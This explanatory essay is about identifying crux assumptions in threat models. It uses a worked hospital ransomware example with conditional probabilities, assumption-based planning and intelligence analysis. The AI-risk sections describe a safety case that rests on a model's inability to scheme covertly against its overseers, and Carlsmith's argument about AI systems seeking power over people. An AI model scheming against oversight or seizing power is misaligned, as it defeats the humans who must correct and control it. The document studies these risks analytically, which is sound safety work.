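# Cruxes in threat-model analysis: finding the assumptions a conclusion depends on and testing whether they are merely convenient

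## What a threat model, an assumption and a crux are

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, the steps involved, and the defences in the way. Security engineers write threat models for software, and AI companies write them for systems they are about to release. The purpose is to reach a conclusion, such as that an attack is too unlikely to justify the cost of stopping it, or that a system is safe enough to sell.

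Every such conclusion depends on assumptions, most of which could be wrong without changing it. A few would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, and people have good evidence for some of these and very little for others. A crux is an assumption that would overturn the conclusion if wrong and that people doubt or dispute. Planners, intelligence analysts, forecasters and safety engineers have all developed methods for finding cruxes, and AI risk researchers have begun to borrow them.

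### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model has five parts: an actor, the actor's capability, the path from first move to final damage, the defences along that path, and the harm itself. Suppose a hospital fears ransomware, malicious software that locks or encrypts files until the victim pays. The actor is a criminal group. Its capability includes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as probing a network, with little human direction. The path starts when the group chooses the hospital as a target. The group then enters the hospital's network and destroys the backup copies of its data, which it must do to prevent a quick recovery. The defences are login controls, backups kept separate from everything else, and a practised recovery plan. The harm is that patient care stops for more than a week.

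Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that assessments of AI misuse routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or ungrounded, and proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Time horizon would matter a good deal in the hospital example, because a group willing to spend three months inside a network is more likely to find the backups than one that wants its money within a week. An analyst who writes only "a ransomware group" has either averaged over the two or assumed one of them without saying so.

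The path can also have gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threat scenarios cover only one essential part of the path to catastrophe, because the whole path involves so much besides the AI model. The developer then tests whether its model uniquely enables that part. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but it assumes that an attacker can't get around the part being tested.

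The term "threat model" comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a "logical entity", such as a piece of data, an application or a whole system. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (2024) organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? SAFECode's *Tactical Threat* (2017) notes that some methods stop at a list of threats, while others also rate how likely each threat is and how bad the consequences would be. Cruxes matter mainly for methods that rate threats, because ratings produce a conclusion, and we can then ask which assumption could overturn it.

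In AI risk, the meaning of "threat modelling" has broadened. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use the term narrowly for the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it more widely, as a process for finding weaknesses in an AI system and anticipating how people could exploit or misuse the system or how it could "otherwise cause harm", which includes accidents.

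Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, drop the human attacker. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model, of how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model, of how that AI leads to catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, by DeepMind's safety researchers in 2022, specifies both. Its development model is scaled-up deep learning with fine-tuning on human feedback. Its risk model is a mixture of systems that exploit flaws in the objective they receive and systems that learn a goal that fits the training data but goes wrong elsewhere.

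A definition that includes "who or what" covers all these uses, and the choice of label matters little. But an analyst estimating how well a defence works has to know whether there is an adversary, because an adversary, unlike a flood, adapts to the defence. For example, a burglar who finds the front door locked tries the window.

### The hospital's numbers, and conditional probability

The hospital wants to know the chance that, within a year, a ransomware group using AI agents halts its patient care for over a week. If that chance exceeded 0.10, the hospital would pay for a second recovery site, a duplicate set of systems in another building. Its analysts break the path to that outcome into four steps.

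| Step | Event | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The group targets the hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | It gets into the network | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | It reaches the backups | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | Recovery takes over a week | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The third column holds conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and the usual notation for "B given A" is P(B | A). Imagine a thousand years like the coming one. In 500 of them the group targets the hospital. In 200 of those 500 it gets in, which is what P(B | A) = 0.4 means. In 100 of those 200 it reaches the backups, and in 60 of those 100 recovery drags on past a week. Sixty years in a thousand is 0.06, and the general rule is the same sum in symbols:

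P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The figure falls short of 0.10, so the hospital keeps its money.

It is easy to leave out the condition. An analyst who asks a colleague for "the chance that they reach the backups this year" will get the figure in the last column, 0.1, which already accounts for the earlier steps. Multiplying all the figures in that column gives 0.0006, which is a hundred times too small.

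A subtler mistake is to ignore how earlier steps change the mix of attackers who reach later ones. Suppose that half the groups that target the hospital are skilled and half are clumsy. A skilled group gets into the network with probability 0.6 and a clumsy one with probability 0.2, which averages to the 0.4 of step B. Once inside, each kind of group has the same probability of reaching the backups as it had of getting in. The right figure for step C is 0.5, because skilled groups make up three quarters of those that get in (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5). Using the simple average of 0.4 instead would lower the final chance to 0.048. AI probably makes this problem worse. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, they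 say, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too.

The direction of a conditional probability also matters. P(D | C), the chance of a long recovery once the group has reached the backups, is 0.6. P(C | D), the chance that the group reached the backups given that it caused a long recovery, is 1, because the hospital's model contains no other route to that harm. *Clarifying AI X-risk* asks the second kind of question: if misaligned AI has caused an existential catastrophe, which threat model most likely brought it about? The paper notes that the answer doesn't depend on how probable the catastrophe is.

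Real models have the same structure. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a cybercrime group that sends carefully targeted phishing messages to a large American company. Their scenario has six components: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of three steps, each conditional on the steps before it, and the damage from a successful attack. Step A in the hospital example combines the first two into one number. In their pilot study, they asked experts about only one step, creating the malware, and told them to assume that the phishing had already worked. They still had to discard the answers of two participants who had misread the question.

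Figures like these are imprecise, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine such models, advises against using their exact numbers for decisions. It includes them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call an attack "unlikely" may have different steps in mind as the obstacle.

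### Assumptions that matter and assumptions in doubt

How much depends on an assumption is separate from how sure people are of it, though the two are often confused. RAND, an American research institute, distinguished them when it used its own method, assumption-based planning, to study the US Army's plans for the early 21st century. It called an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan, and asked separately which of the important assumptions were vulnerable to change over the next 15 to 20 years. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) also treats the search for "load-bearing" assumptions separately from the search for vulnerable ones.

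A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change in the conclusion or plan. The hospital assumes, for example, that it has backups. Without them, an intruder would have nothing further to reach, so the probability of step C would become 1 and the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.12, enough to justify the second site. This assumption is load-bearing, but it is not a crux because nobody doubts that the backups exist. The hospital's technicians restore lost files from them every week.

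It is just as common for an assumption to be uncertain but have little or no effect on the conclusion. The hospital's analysts have no idea whether the group would also steal patient files and threaten to publish them. That would be serious, but it doesn't affect whether care stops for over a week. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* gives a real case. Planners assumed that a force of Iraqi expatriates would help provide security in Iraq. The assumption proved false, but this hardly mattered because the force was so small.

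Suppose the hospital's network manager believes an intruder would need a separate password to touch the backups, but an outside tester believes the ordinary administrator's password opens them. If the tester is right, an intruder reaches the backups perhaps nine times in ten, and the overall chance becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108. The assumption that the backups need a separate password is load-bearing, and two informed people disagree about it, which makes it a crux. A crux is a load-bearing assumption that is also uncertain or disputed, so that settling it would change the conclusion or decision. An afternoon spent checking the login settings would be more useful here than a month of research into data theft. Decision analysts measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer before making it.

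An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false within the period the analysis covers. The separate password may exist today but disappear in the spring, when the hospital changes its backup supplier. An assumption can therefore need watching even when everyone knows it is true.

This sense of "crux" owes much to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which in 2016 published a guide to the double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. In its example, someone thinks middle-school pupils should wear uniforms because they believe uniforms blur class distinctions. The belief about class distinctions is a crux if finding it false would be enough to change the person's mind about uniforms. CFAR concedes that there may be no single crux, and that a person may instead have eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain the view. Similarly, in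 the hospital example, two changes may reach the threshold only when combined. Raising step C to 0.7 gives a chance of 0.084, and raising step D to 0.8 gives 0.08, but raising both gives 0.112.

### A crux for what?

Whether something is a crux depends on the conclusion being tested. Every step in the hospital's path is a crux for the claim that the attack could happen, since removing any one of them removes the attack. But the hospital has decided against the second site, and evidence that the group could never get into the network would only confirm that choice. The decision depends on whatever keeps the estimate below 0.10.

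Step D, a recovery of more than a week, is not a crux for buying the site, even if the analysts have almost no idea how long recovery would take. If such a recovery were certain, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, which does not exceed the threshold. With the other steps as they stand, no discovery about recovery time could therefore persuade the hospital to buy. Recovery time would become a crux, without anyone learning more about it, if the hospital were instead considering a cheaper option, such as a contract with a neighbouring hospital to take its patients, that was worth signing if the chance exceeded 0.05. The hospital would sign if D were 0.6, which makes the chance 0.06, but not if D were 0.4, which makes it 0.04.

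The same is true of conclusions stated in words. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) based on its model being unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its overseers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case relies on a threat model in which severe harm requires an AI to have both situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances) and stealth. The reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that require neither, and they argue that mundane unreliability could be one. This objection doesn't affect the conclusion that the model cannot scheme, but it challenges a crux of the conclusion that the model will not cause severe harm.

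Jackson and colleagues conclude that the same risk model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Two models can give very different estimates of expected annual damage and still rank three countermeasures in the same order. That difference matters to a regulator who has to compare the damage with a legal limit, but not to someone who only has to choose among the countermeasures. An analyst should therefore write down the decision before looking for its cruxes.

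An apparent crux can mislead in two ways. It may be a convenient assumption, which people hold because it makes the work easier or favours a conclusion they want, rather than because evidence supports it. Or it may be a narrative device, a detail that makes a scenario concrete but that the analyst could replace without changing the conclusion.

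## Listing the assumptions

Someone has to write an assumption down before anyone can test it, and planners rarely write down more than a few of theirs. RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990 to help planners list the rest. US intelligence agencies use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. Both methods start with a finished plan or judgement and work back to the assumptions behind it.

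### The five steps of assumption-based planning

Dewar and three RAND colleagues set out the method in 1993:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find out which of them are vulnerable. The planners fix a time horizon, collect events that could plausibly happen within it, and look for any event that would make an assumption false.
3. Choose signposts, observable events that would show an assumption failing.
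4. Plan shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold (or to fail, if the planners would rather it did).
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for an assumption's failure.

Suppose the hospital wants its backups to keep requiring a separate password. Writing that requirement into the next supplier's contract would be a shaping action. Buying a stock of paper charts, in case an intruder destroys the backups anyway, would be a hedging action. Steps 3 to 5 depend on the results of steps 1 and 2, but planners can take those last three steps in any order, or stop early.

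Dewar and colleagues at RAND define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They deliberately made the definition independent of whether the assertion is true. They point out that "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact but is a judgement, because the number comes from indirect measurement. An analyst who lists only the statements that people doubt will miss the judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts, which the RAND team expected to cause the most serious disruptions.

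This definition covers almost anything, including the laws of physics, so RAND uses its negation test to keep only the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan. For example, the Army's draft doctrine for future wars assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for this, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not important in RAND's sense. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the doctrine would have serious problems, so RAND kept that assumption on the list.

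### Finding the assumptions nobody stated

Explicit assumptions are easy to collect. Planners are told to make some, such as that NATO will still exist in 20 years, and choose others themselves. Implicit assumptions are either unrecognised or suppressed (known but not mentioned). The Army's doctrine took for granted that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which Army planners presumably don't want to question.

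The RAND team read the documents behind the doctrine, identified about two dozen assumptions, and went through them with the people who had written it. The team and the writers agreed on 23, 15 explicit and eight implicit. RAND printed nine of these as examples and judged only the implicit ones among them arguably important. Nine examples are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a report's opening list of assumptions is a poor place to look for its cruxes.

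An analyst can find implicit assumptions by looking for choices in the plan. "We will stress offensive operations" is a choice that makes sense only if some feature of the world favours attack, and the analyst can ask what that feature is. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals much less, because no army would choose the opposite. A missing fallback can also point to an assumption. To show that the doctrine relied on long-range weapons, the RAND team noted each place where the weapons had to work and the lack of any discussion of what to do if they didn't. The planners may resist such a claim, so the analyst has to support it with evidence from documents, speeches, earlier studies and remarks in meetings.

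Dewar's 2002 book suggests more places to look for assumptions. A plan can create new ones. A company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factory may come to depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, and may overlook this in its enthusiasm for the new factory. An organisation can also lose sight of assumptions it once made openly, because it succeeded and then built them into its standard procedures. Outsiders notice assumptions that planners miss, so Dewar recommends showing them the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since people enjoy adding to such a list.

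Interviewers can also uncover assumptions by first asking an expert to commit to a view. *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013) describes software that prompts intelligence analysts for a "first-blush" reaction to the evidence and then for everything that could undermine that reaction. When the developers tried the technique in interviews with Army intelligence officers, they reported getting a lot of unexpected information. They don't appear to have compared it with an ordinary interview, which might have produced just as much.

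Dewar says that a typical application of assumption-based planning turns up one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, for example, his team suggested to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to think about a downturn, but ran out of time when the market fell. Dewar concedes that nobody can directly measure how many surprises the method has prevented. He also invented the method and is the source of these accounts, which can't include the assumptions it missed.

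### The hospital's unstated assumptions

The hospital decided against a second recovery site because its estimate of 0.06 was below the 0.10 threshold. Its analysts never wrote down any of the following assumptions.

| Unstated assumption | What happens if it is false | Chance of the harm | Does the hospital now buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backups can rebuild every system at once | Recovery is just as slow when the backups survive | 0.12 | Yes |
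| The hospital faces at most one attack a year | Any year with an attack has two | 0.113 | Yes |
| The attack comes through the hospital's own network | An attack on its records supplier adds a separate 0.05 chance | 0.107 | Yes |
| The recovery staff are available | The attack comes in a holiday week and recovery always takes over a week | 0.10 | No |
| The second site would survive the attack | The same administrator's account controls both sites | 0.06 | No |

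The technicians' weekly restores cover only single files, and they have never rebuilt the whole hospital from the backups. The table counts a long recovery only after an intruder reaches the backups, so it quietly gives a long recovery no chance at all when the backups survive. Call that missing probability q. The full calculation is then

0.5 × 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q).

With q = 0, this gives the original 0.06. If untested backups are no better than destroyed ones, q is 0.6 and the answer is 0.12. The hospital would buy the second site for any q above 0.4, so its decision depends on the assumption. Since nobody has evidence either way, the assumption is also a crux.

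Multiplying steps B, C and D gives each attack a 0.12 chance of success. If the hospital faces two independent attacks in any year it is attacked, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 0.5 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.88), or about 0.113. That overstates the effect of a second attack, because a login control that stops one group will probably stop the next. The analysts should still keep the assumption on the list and note this doubt beside it.

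The last two assumptions don't change today's decision. The one about the location of the administrator's account is the kind that a plan introduces. It would matter a great deal if another assumption failed and the hospital decided to buy, because an intruder with that account could destroy both sites.

How the analyst words an assumption affects whether anyone can check it. *Inside Out* (2025), which is about data analysis, proposes writing assumptions as checks that come out either true or false. "The backups are reliable" is too vague for such a check. The analyst could instead write "Since January, technicians have rebuilt the entire patient-record system from backups in under three days," which the hospital would immediately find to be false. The negation test works well on statements like these but badly on numbers. If the 0.4 for getting into the network is wrong, the true figure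 could be 0.39 or 0.9, so the analyst needs to do a sensitivity analysis, varying the number across its plausible range to see how the result changes.

### The key assumptions check and the Iraq estimate

Assumption-based planning deals with the future, but people also make assumptions about the present, especially when an adversary is hiding something. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of techniques for intelligence analysts, starts from the premise that foreign intentions and capabilities are hard to judge because information is incomplete and the human mind is limited. One of its techniques is the key assumptions check. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and base their assessment on, often without realizing it.

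Analysts first write out their current judgement where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the judgement to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the judgement depends on and ask what information would undermine them. This check is most useful at the start of a project, but it also suits a group that has worked on one problem for so long that it has stopped questioning its view.

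*A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the check with the 2002 Washington-area sniper case. Investigators were looking for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. Listing these assumptions separately shows that some had better support than others. Past cases made it likely that the sniper was a man, for instance, but the van depended on witness reports in a region full of white vans. Police eventually arrested two people, neither of them white, in a dark blue car.

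In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. As a result, a reader could not tell which statements were findings and which had started out as assumptions. The committee also found that the agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions but hadn't used them.

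In 2005, a presidential commission described how an unnoticed assumption affected analysis of Iraq's chemical weapons. Analysts treated a certain type of tanker truck at Iraqi sites as a sign of chemical weapons activity, and satellite pictures seemed to show that activity increasing. But the agencies had also been taking more pictures of those sites, which could have produced the apparent increase by itself. The analysts didn't realise this and assumed that the agencies were photographing the sites about as often as before. The evidence of growing activity depended on that assumption, which was so ordinary that nobody would think to question it.

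American intelligence standards now direct analysts to separate assumptions from what they know and what they conclude. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions.

### How good the evidence for these checks is

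After the Iraq failure, the agencies made much more use of "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods such as the key assumptions check, but made little effort to find out whether they work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis.

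Artner and colleagues could find only a few experiments on analytic techniques, and the results were mixed. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two trials from 2000 but had little effect in the other. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested a technique in which analysts compare rival explanations against the evidence. The technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. In some studies, assigning a devil's advocate to argue the other side left a group more confident in the view it already preferred. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique, presumably including the assumptions check, counters the error it targets.

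They also reviewed 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Of these, 23 showed no sign of a structured technique, and only one centred on an assumptions check. That assessment identified four assumptions that a widely shared judgement depended on. For each, it gave the evidence on both sides, the gaps in that evidence, the consequences of being wrong, and any signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was. The reviewers thought this worked well for specialists, but not for a senior reader who wanted a single forecast.

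The reviewers found that papers using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. This is weak evidence of better analysis, because many of these papers used scenarios, which cover several outcomes by design. The reviewers judged quality themselves and didn't test whether the forecasts came true. They also found that many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, opened with a list of key assumptions but never offered an alternative hypothesis. Listing assumptions achieves little if analysts then write as though all of them were true.

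The reasons to list a threat model's assumptions are mostly practical. The list takes an afternoon to make and shows other people which assumptions to challenge. Nobody has shown that making one leads to more accurate conclusions, so a reader shouldn't trust a threat model more merely because it includes a list.

### Published risk models for AI

Researchers in AI risk modelling want developers to write down much more than they do now. Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model needs both the causal paths from hazard to harm and estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. The public scenarios they reviewed tend to cover a single kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path. Public estimates mostly measure what an AI model can do. Touzet and colleagues consider such measurements only an input to a risk model, because they leave out who would use the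 capability, against whom, and what would stop them.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a register of the assumptions behind every number in a risk model, with the evidence for each assumption and the modelers' confidence in it. The hospital's entry for step C might read: "backups need a separate password; evidence, the network manager's word; confidence, low." When the tester's report arrived, the analysts would know which number to revisit. The experts generally agreed that events such as the release of a much more capable AI model should prompt revisions, and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. Jackson and colleagues also recommend incentives for developers to disclose their assumptions and evidence. Workshop participants suggested sharing the most detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, since a full attack path could help an attacker.

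AI developers publish very little of this analysis in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks and found that only Meta and xAI set out concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta describes an AI system that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. xAI divides the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company gives probability or severity scores for its risk models.

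The frameworks contain even less about assumptions. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions that its safeguards against losing control of an AI system depend on, and ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for acknowledging that such safeguards need assumptions about things like the model's propensities, but it didn't state the assumptions for each safeguard. Most companies also didn't explain why they leave out certain risks. A company that leaves out a risk is assuming that it is too small or too speculative to matter, and readers can't apply the negation test to that reason if the company doesn't state it.

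These scores need careful interpretation. The assessors looked only at the frameworks, so a company that documents its threat models elsewhere, or keeps them private, gets no credit for them. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The standard they applied, which one of them had helped to write, draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have had decades to develop their practices.

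### When the list is long enough

RAND sets no target for the number of assumptions, but says 2,000 is clearly too many. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to include doubtful cases at first, because the search for vulnerable assumptions will remove many of them. If the list is still too long, planners can count an assumption as important only if its failure would require a bigger change in the plan. Senior people should help make these cuts, since each one removes a possible warning to them.

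Nobody can know that a list of assumptions is complete. The RAND team wasn't very worried about this, because an organisation that plans repeatedly will find more assumptions each time, and the team thought studying the important ones already found mattered more. That is reasonable for an army that revises its doctrine every few years, but less reassuring for a hospital whose missed assumption lets an attack succeed, or for an AI developer facing a harm that can't be undone.

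Jackson and colleagues ran into the same problem with whole scenarios. They know of no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and they suggest that many risk models may give only a lower bound, since every omitted route to harm would add to the total. The hospital should treat its 0.06 as a lower bound too, at least until it has looked into its records supplier.

The hospital's analysts can stop when they have questioned every row of the four-step table and newcomers have nothing to add that would push the estimate past 0.10. The newcomers should include people who see the hospital differently, such as a night-shift nurse and an engineer from the backup supplier. The analysts should also keep on the list any assumption whose failure would bring the estimate just short of 0.10. If the recovery staff are away, for example, a slight rise in the estimate for any earlier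 step would justify the second site.

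## Drawing the argument as a map

A list of assumptions doesn't show how they are connected. Two assumptions on the hospital's list might both depend on how carefully its staff protect their passwords, in which case they would tend to fail together. An argument map is a diagram that shows these connections, with lines marking which claims support, oppose or depend on others. An analyst can also add probabilities to the lines and recalculate the conclusion, which changes in the hospital's case.

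### Claims, reasons and objections

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught university students to draw argument maps using simple conventions. Each claim goes in a box, with the conclusion at the top. A reason is one or more claims under a green bracket labelled "because", and an objection is one or more claims under a red bracket labelled "however". Claims share a bracket if none of them supports the conclusion without the others, and get separate brackets if each would support it alone. A dashed border marks a claim that the argument needs but its author never stated, and a thicker line means stronger evidence.

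Written as an outline, part of the hospital's map looks like this:

- The hospital should not buy a second recovery site.
  - *Because* the chance of a long halt is 0.10 or less, *and* the site is worth its price only above 0.10.
    - *Because* most attackers never get into the network.
    - *Because* many intruders never reach the backups.
      - *Because* the backups need a separate password, *and* an intruder would not find it.
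        - *However*, an outside tester says the ordinary administrator's password opens them.

Claims joined by "and" support the conclusion only together. If the directors decided that the site was worth buying at a chance of 0.05, a chance of 0.06 would no longer be a reason to do without it. The two reasons for thinking the chance is low each support that claim separately. Even if every attacker got into the network, the difficulty of reaching the backups would still make a long halt less likely.

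This difference helps in the search for cruxes. If claims support a conclusion only when taken together, refuting one removes the whole reason, but a conclusion supported by several separate reasons may survive the loss of any one of them. CFAR's guide, for example, describes a view that rests on eight beliefs and needs only five.

The analyst should then ask whether any assumption belongs under more than one branch. Attackers often get into a network through an old account that nobody closed, and the same carelessness can give them an administrator's access to the backups. "The hospital manages its accounts well" therefore belongs under both of the reasons for thinking the chance is low. It needs a dashed border, because nobody had stated it. It is better to draw one box with a line to each reason, because an analyst who writes the assumption twice may never notice that the two boxes are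 the same. The two reasons are less separate than they looked, since a single discovery about the accounts could weaken both.

### From the map to a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a map of this kind with numbers. Each box holds a claim, and an arrow from one box to another means the probability of the second claim depends on whether the first is true. The arrows can't form a loop. Each box has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of its claim for every combination of true and false among the boxes that point to it.

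The hospital's four steps already form a simple network. Suppose its analysts discover that the 0.5 for step C, reaching the backups, was an average over all hospitals. Half of those hospitals have weak account management, which makes both getting in (step B) and reaching the backups much easier. The analysts add a box for weak account management, with arrows to steps B and C.

| Account management | Share of hospitals | B, given an attack | C, given B | B and C together |
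|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average over hospitals | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The averages for B and C are the hospital's original figures, and multiplying them gives 0.20. But the chance of both steps is 0.48 in half of the hospitals and 0.04 in the other half, which averages 0.26. The chance of a long halt is therefore 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.078, or 7.8% rather than 6%.

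This is the same mistake as with skilled and clumsy attackers, except that here the hospitals differ. Three quarters of the break-ins happen at hospitals with weak accounts, so the figure for step C should have been 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The gap between 0.26 and 0.20 is the covariance of the two chances, which measures how much they rise and fall together from one hospital to another. It can also be negative, for example if hospitals that spent heavily on keeping intruders out neglected their backups. B and C might then be 0.6 and 0.2 in half of the hospitals, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the rest. The averages would be the same as before, but the chance of both steps happening would be only 0.14, and the final chance would be 0.042.

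At 0.078 the hospital still wouldn't buy the second site. But that figure is an average over hospitals with weak accounts and hospitals with sound ones. If the hospital's own accounts are weak, the chance is 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.144, and it should buy. If they are sound, the chance is 0.012, and it shouldn't. The state of the accounts is therefore a crux, and the original table had no row for it. Jackson and colleagues object that most AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which amounts to leaving out boxes like this one.

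Extra arrows mean more probabilities to estimate. A box that depends on n yes-or-no boxes needs 2ⁿ of them, so a step with five such influences needs 32. A shared cause is worth adding only where there is some reason to think it substantially changes two or more steps.

### Three maps of AI risk

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of fifteen disputed hypotheses and the problems and research approaches that each one favours or disfavours. One is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at almost all economically relevant thinking, will behave like a single goal-directed agent. They call this a strong crux for people who want something close to a mathematical proof that an AI is safe. Another hypothesis, that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, affects several parts of the diagram because a jump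 would leave less time to correct mistakes. Anyone who hopes to use trial and error to make AI systems accept correction has to reject this hypothesis.

Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows in this diagram stand for evidence or a loose relation, not logical implication. They also tell readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagree with the reasoning beside it. Some arrows had no written reasoning, and when a reader asked about one of them a few months later, one of the makers replied that the original reason was no longer certain.

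*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model that builds on this diagram, a literature review and discussions with experts. The model covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might grow, whether training could produce systems with objectives of their own, how much safety research would help, and the ways people could lose control. The team built it in software that can take probability estimates, so in principle a user can calculate how a disagreement about one box changes the final answer. A later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aims to automate this kind of modelling with Bayesian networks.

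*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts numbers on an argument with a much simpler structure. The argument is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Its six premises all concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises before it | Running product |
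|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
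| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he revised it to more than 10%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regards a product like this as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

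The argument is a single chain, like the hospital's four steps, so it is open to the same mistake. How cautious developers and governments are plausibly affects both whether AI systems ever do a trillion dollars of damage and whether anyone then stops the damage from spreading. If the damage has happened, developers and governments are probably less careful than we would have guessed beforehand, which makes the later loss of control more likely too. Carlsmith's 40% is conditional, so it should include this adjustment. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

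### The multiple-stage fallacy

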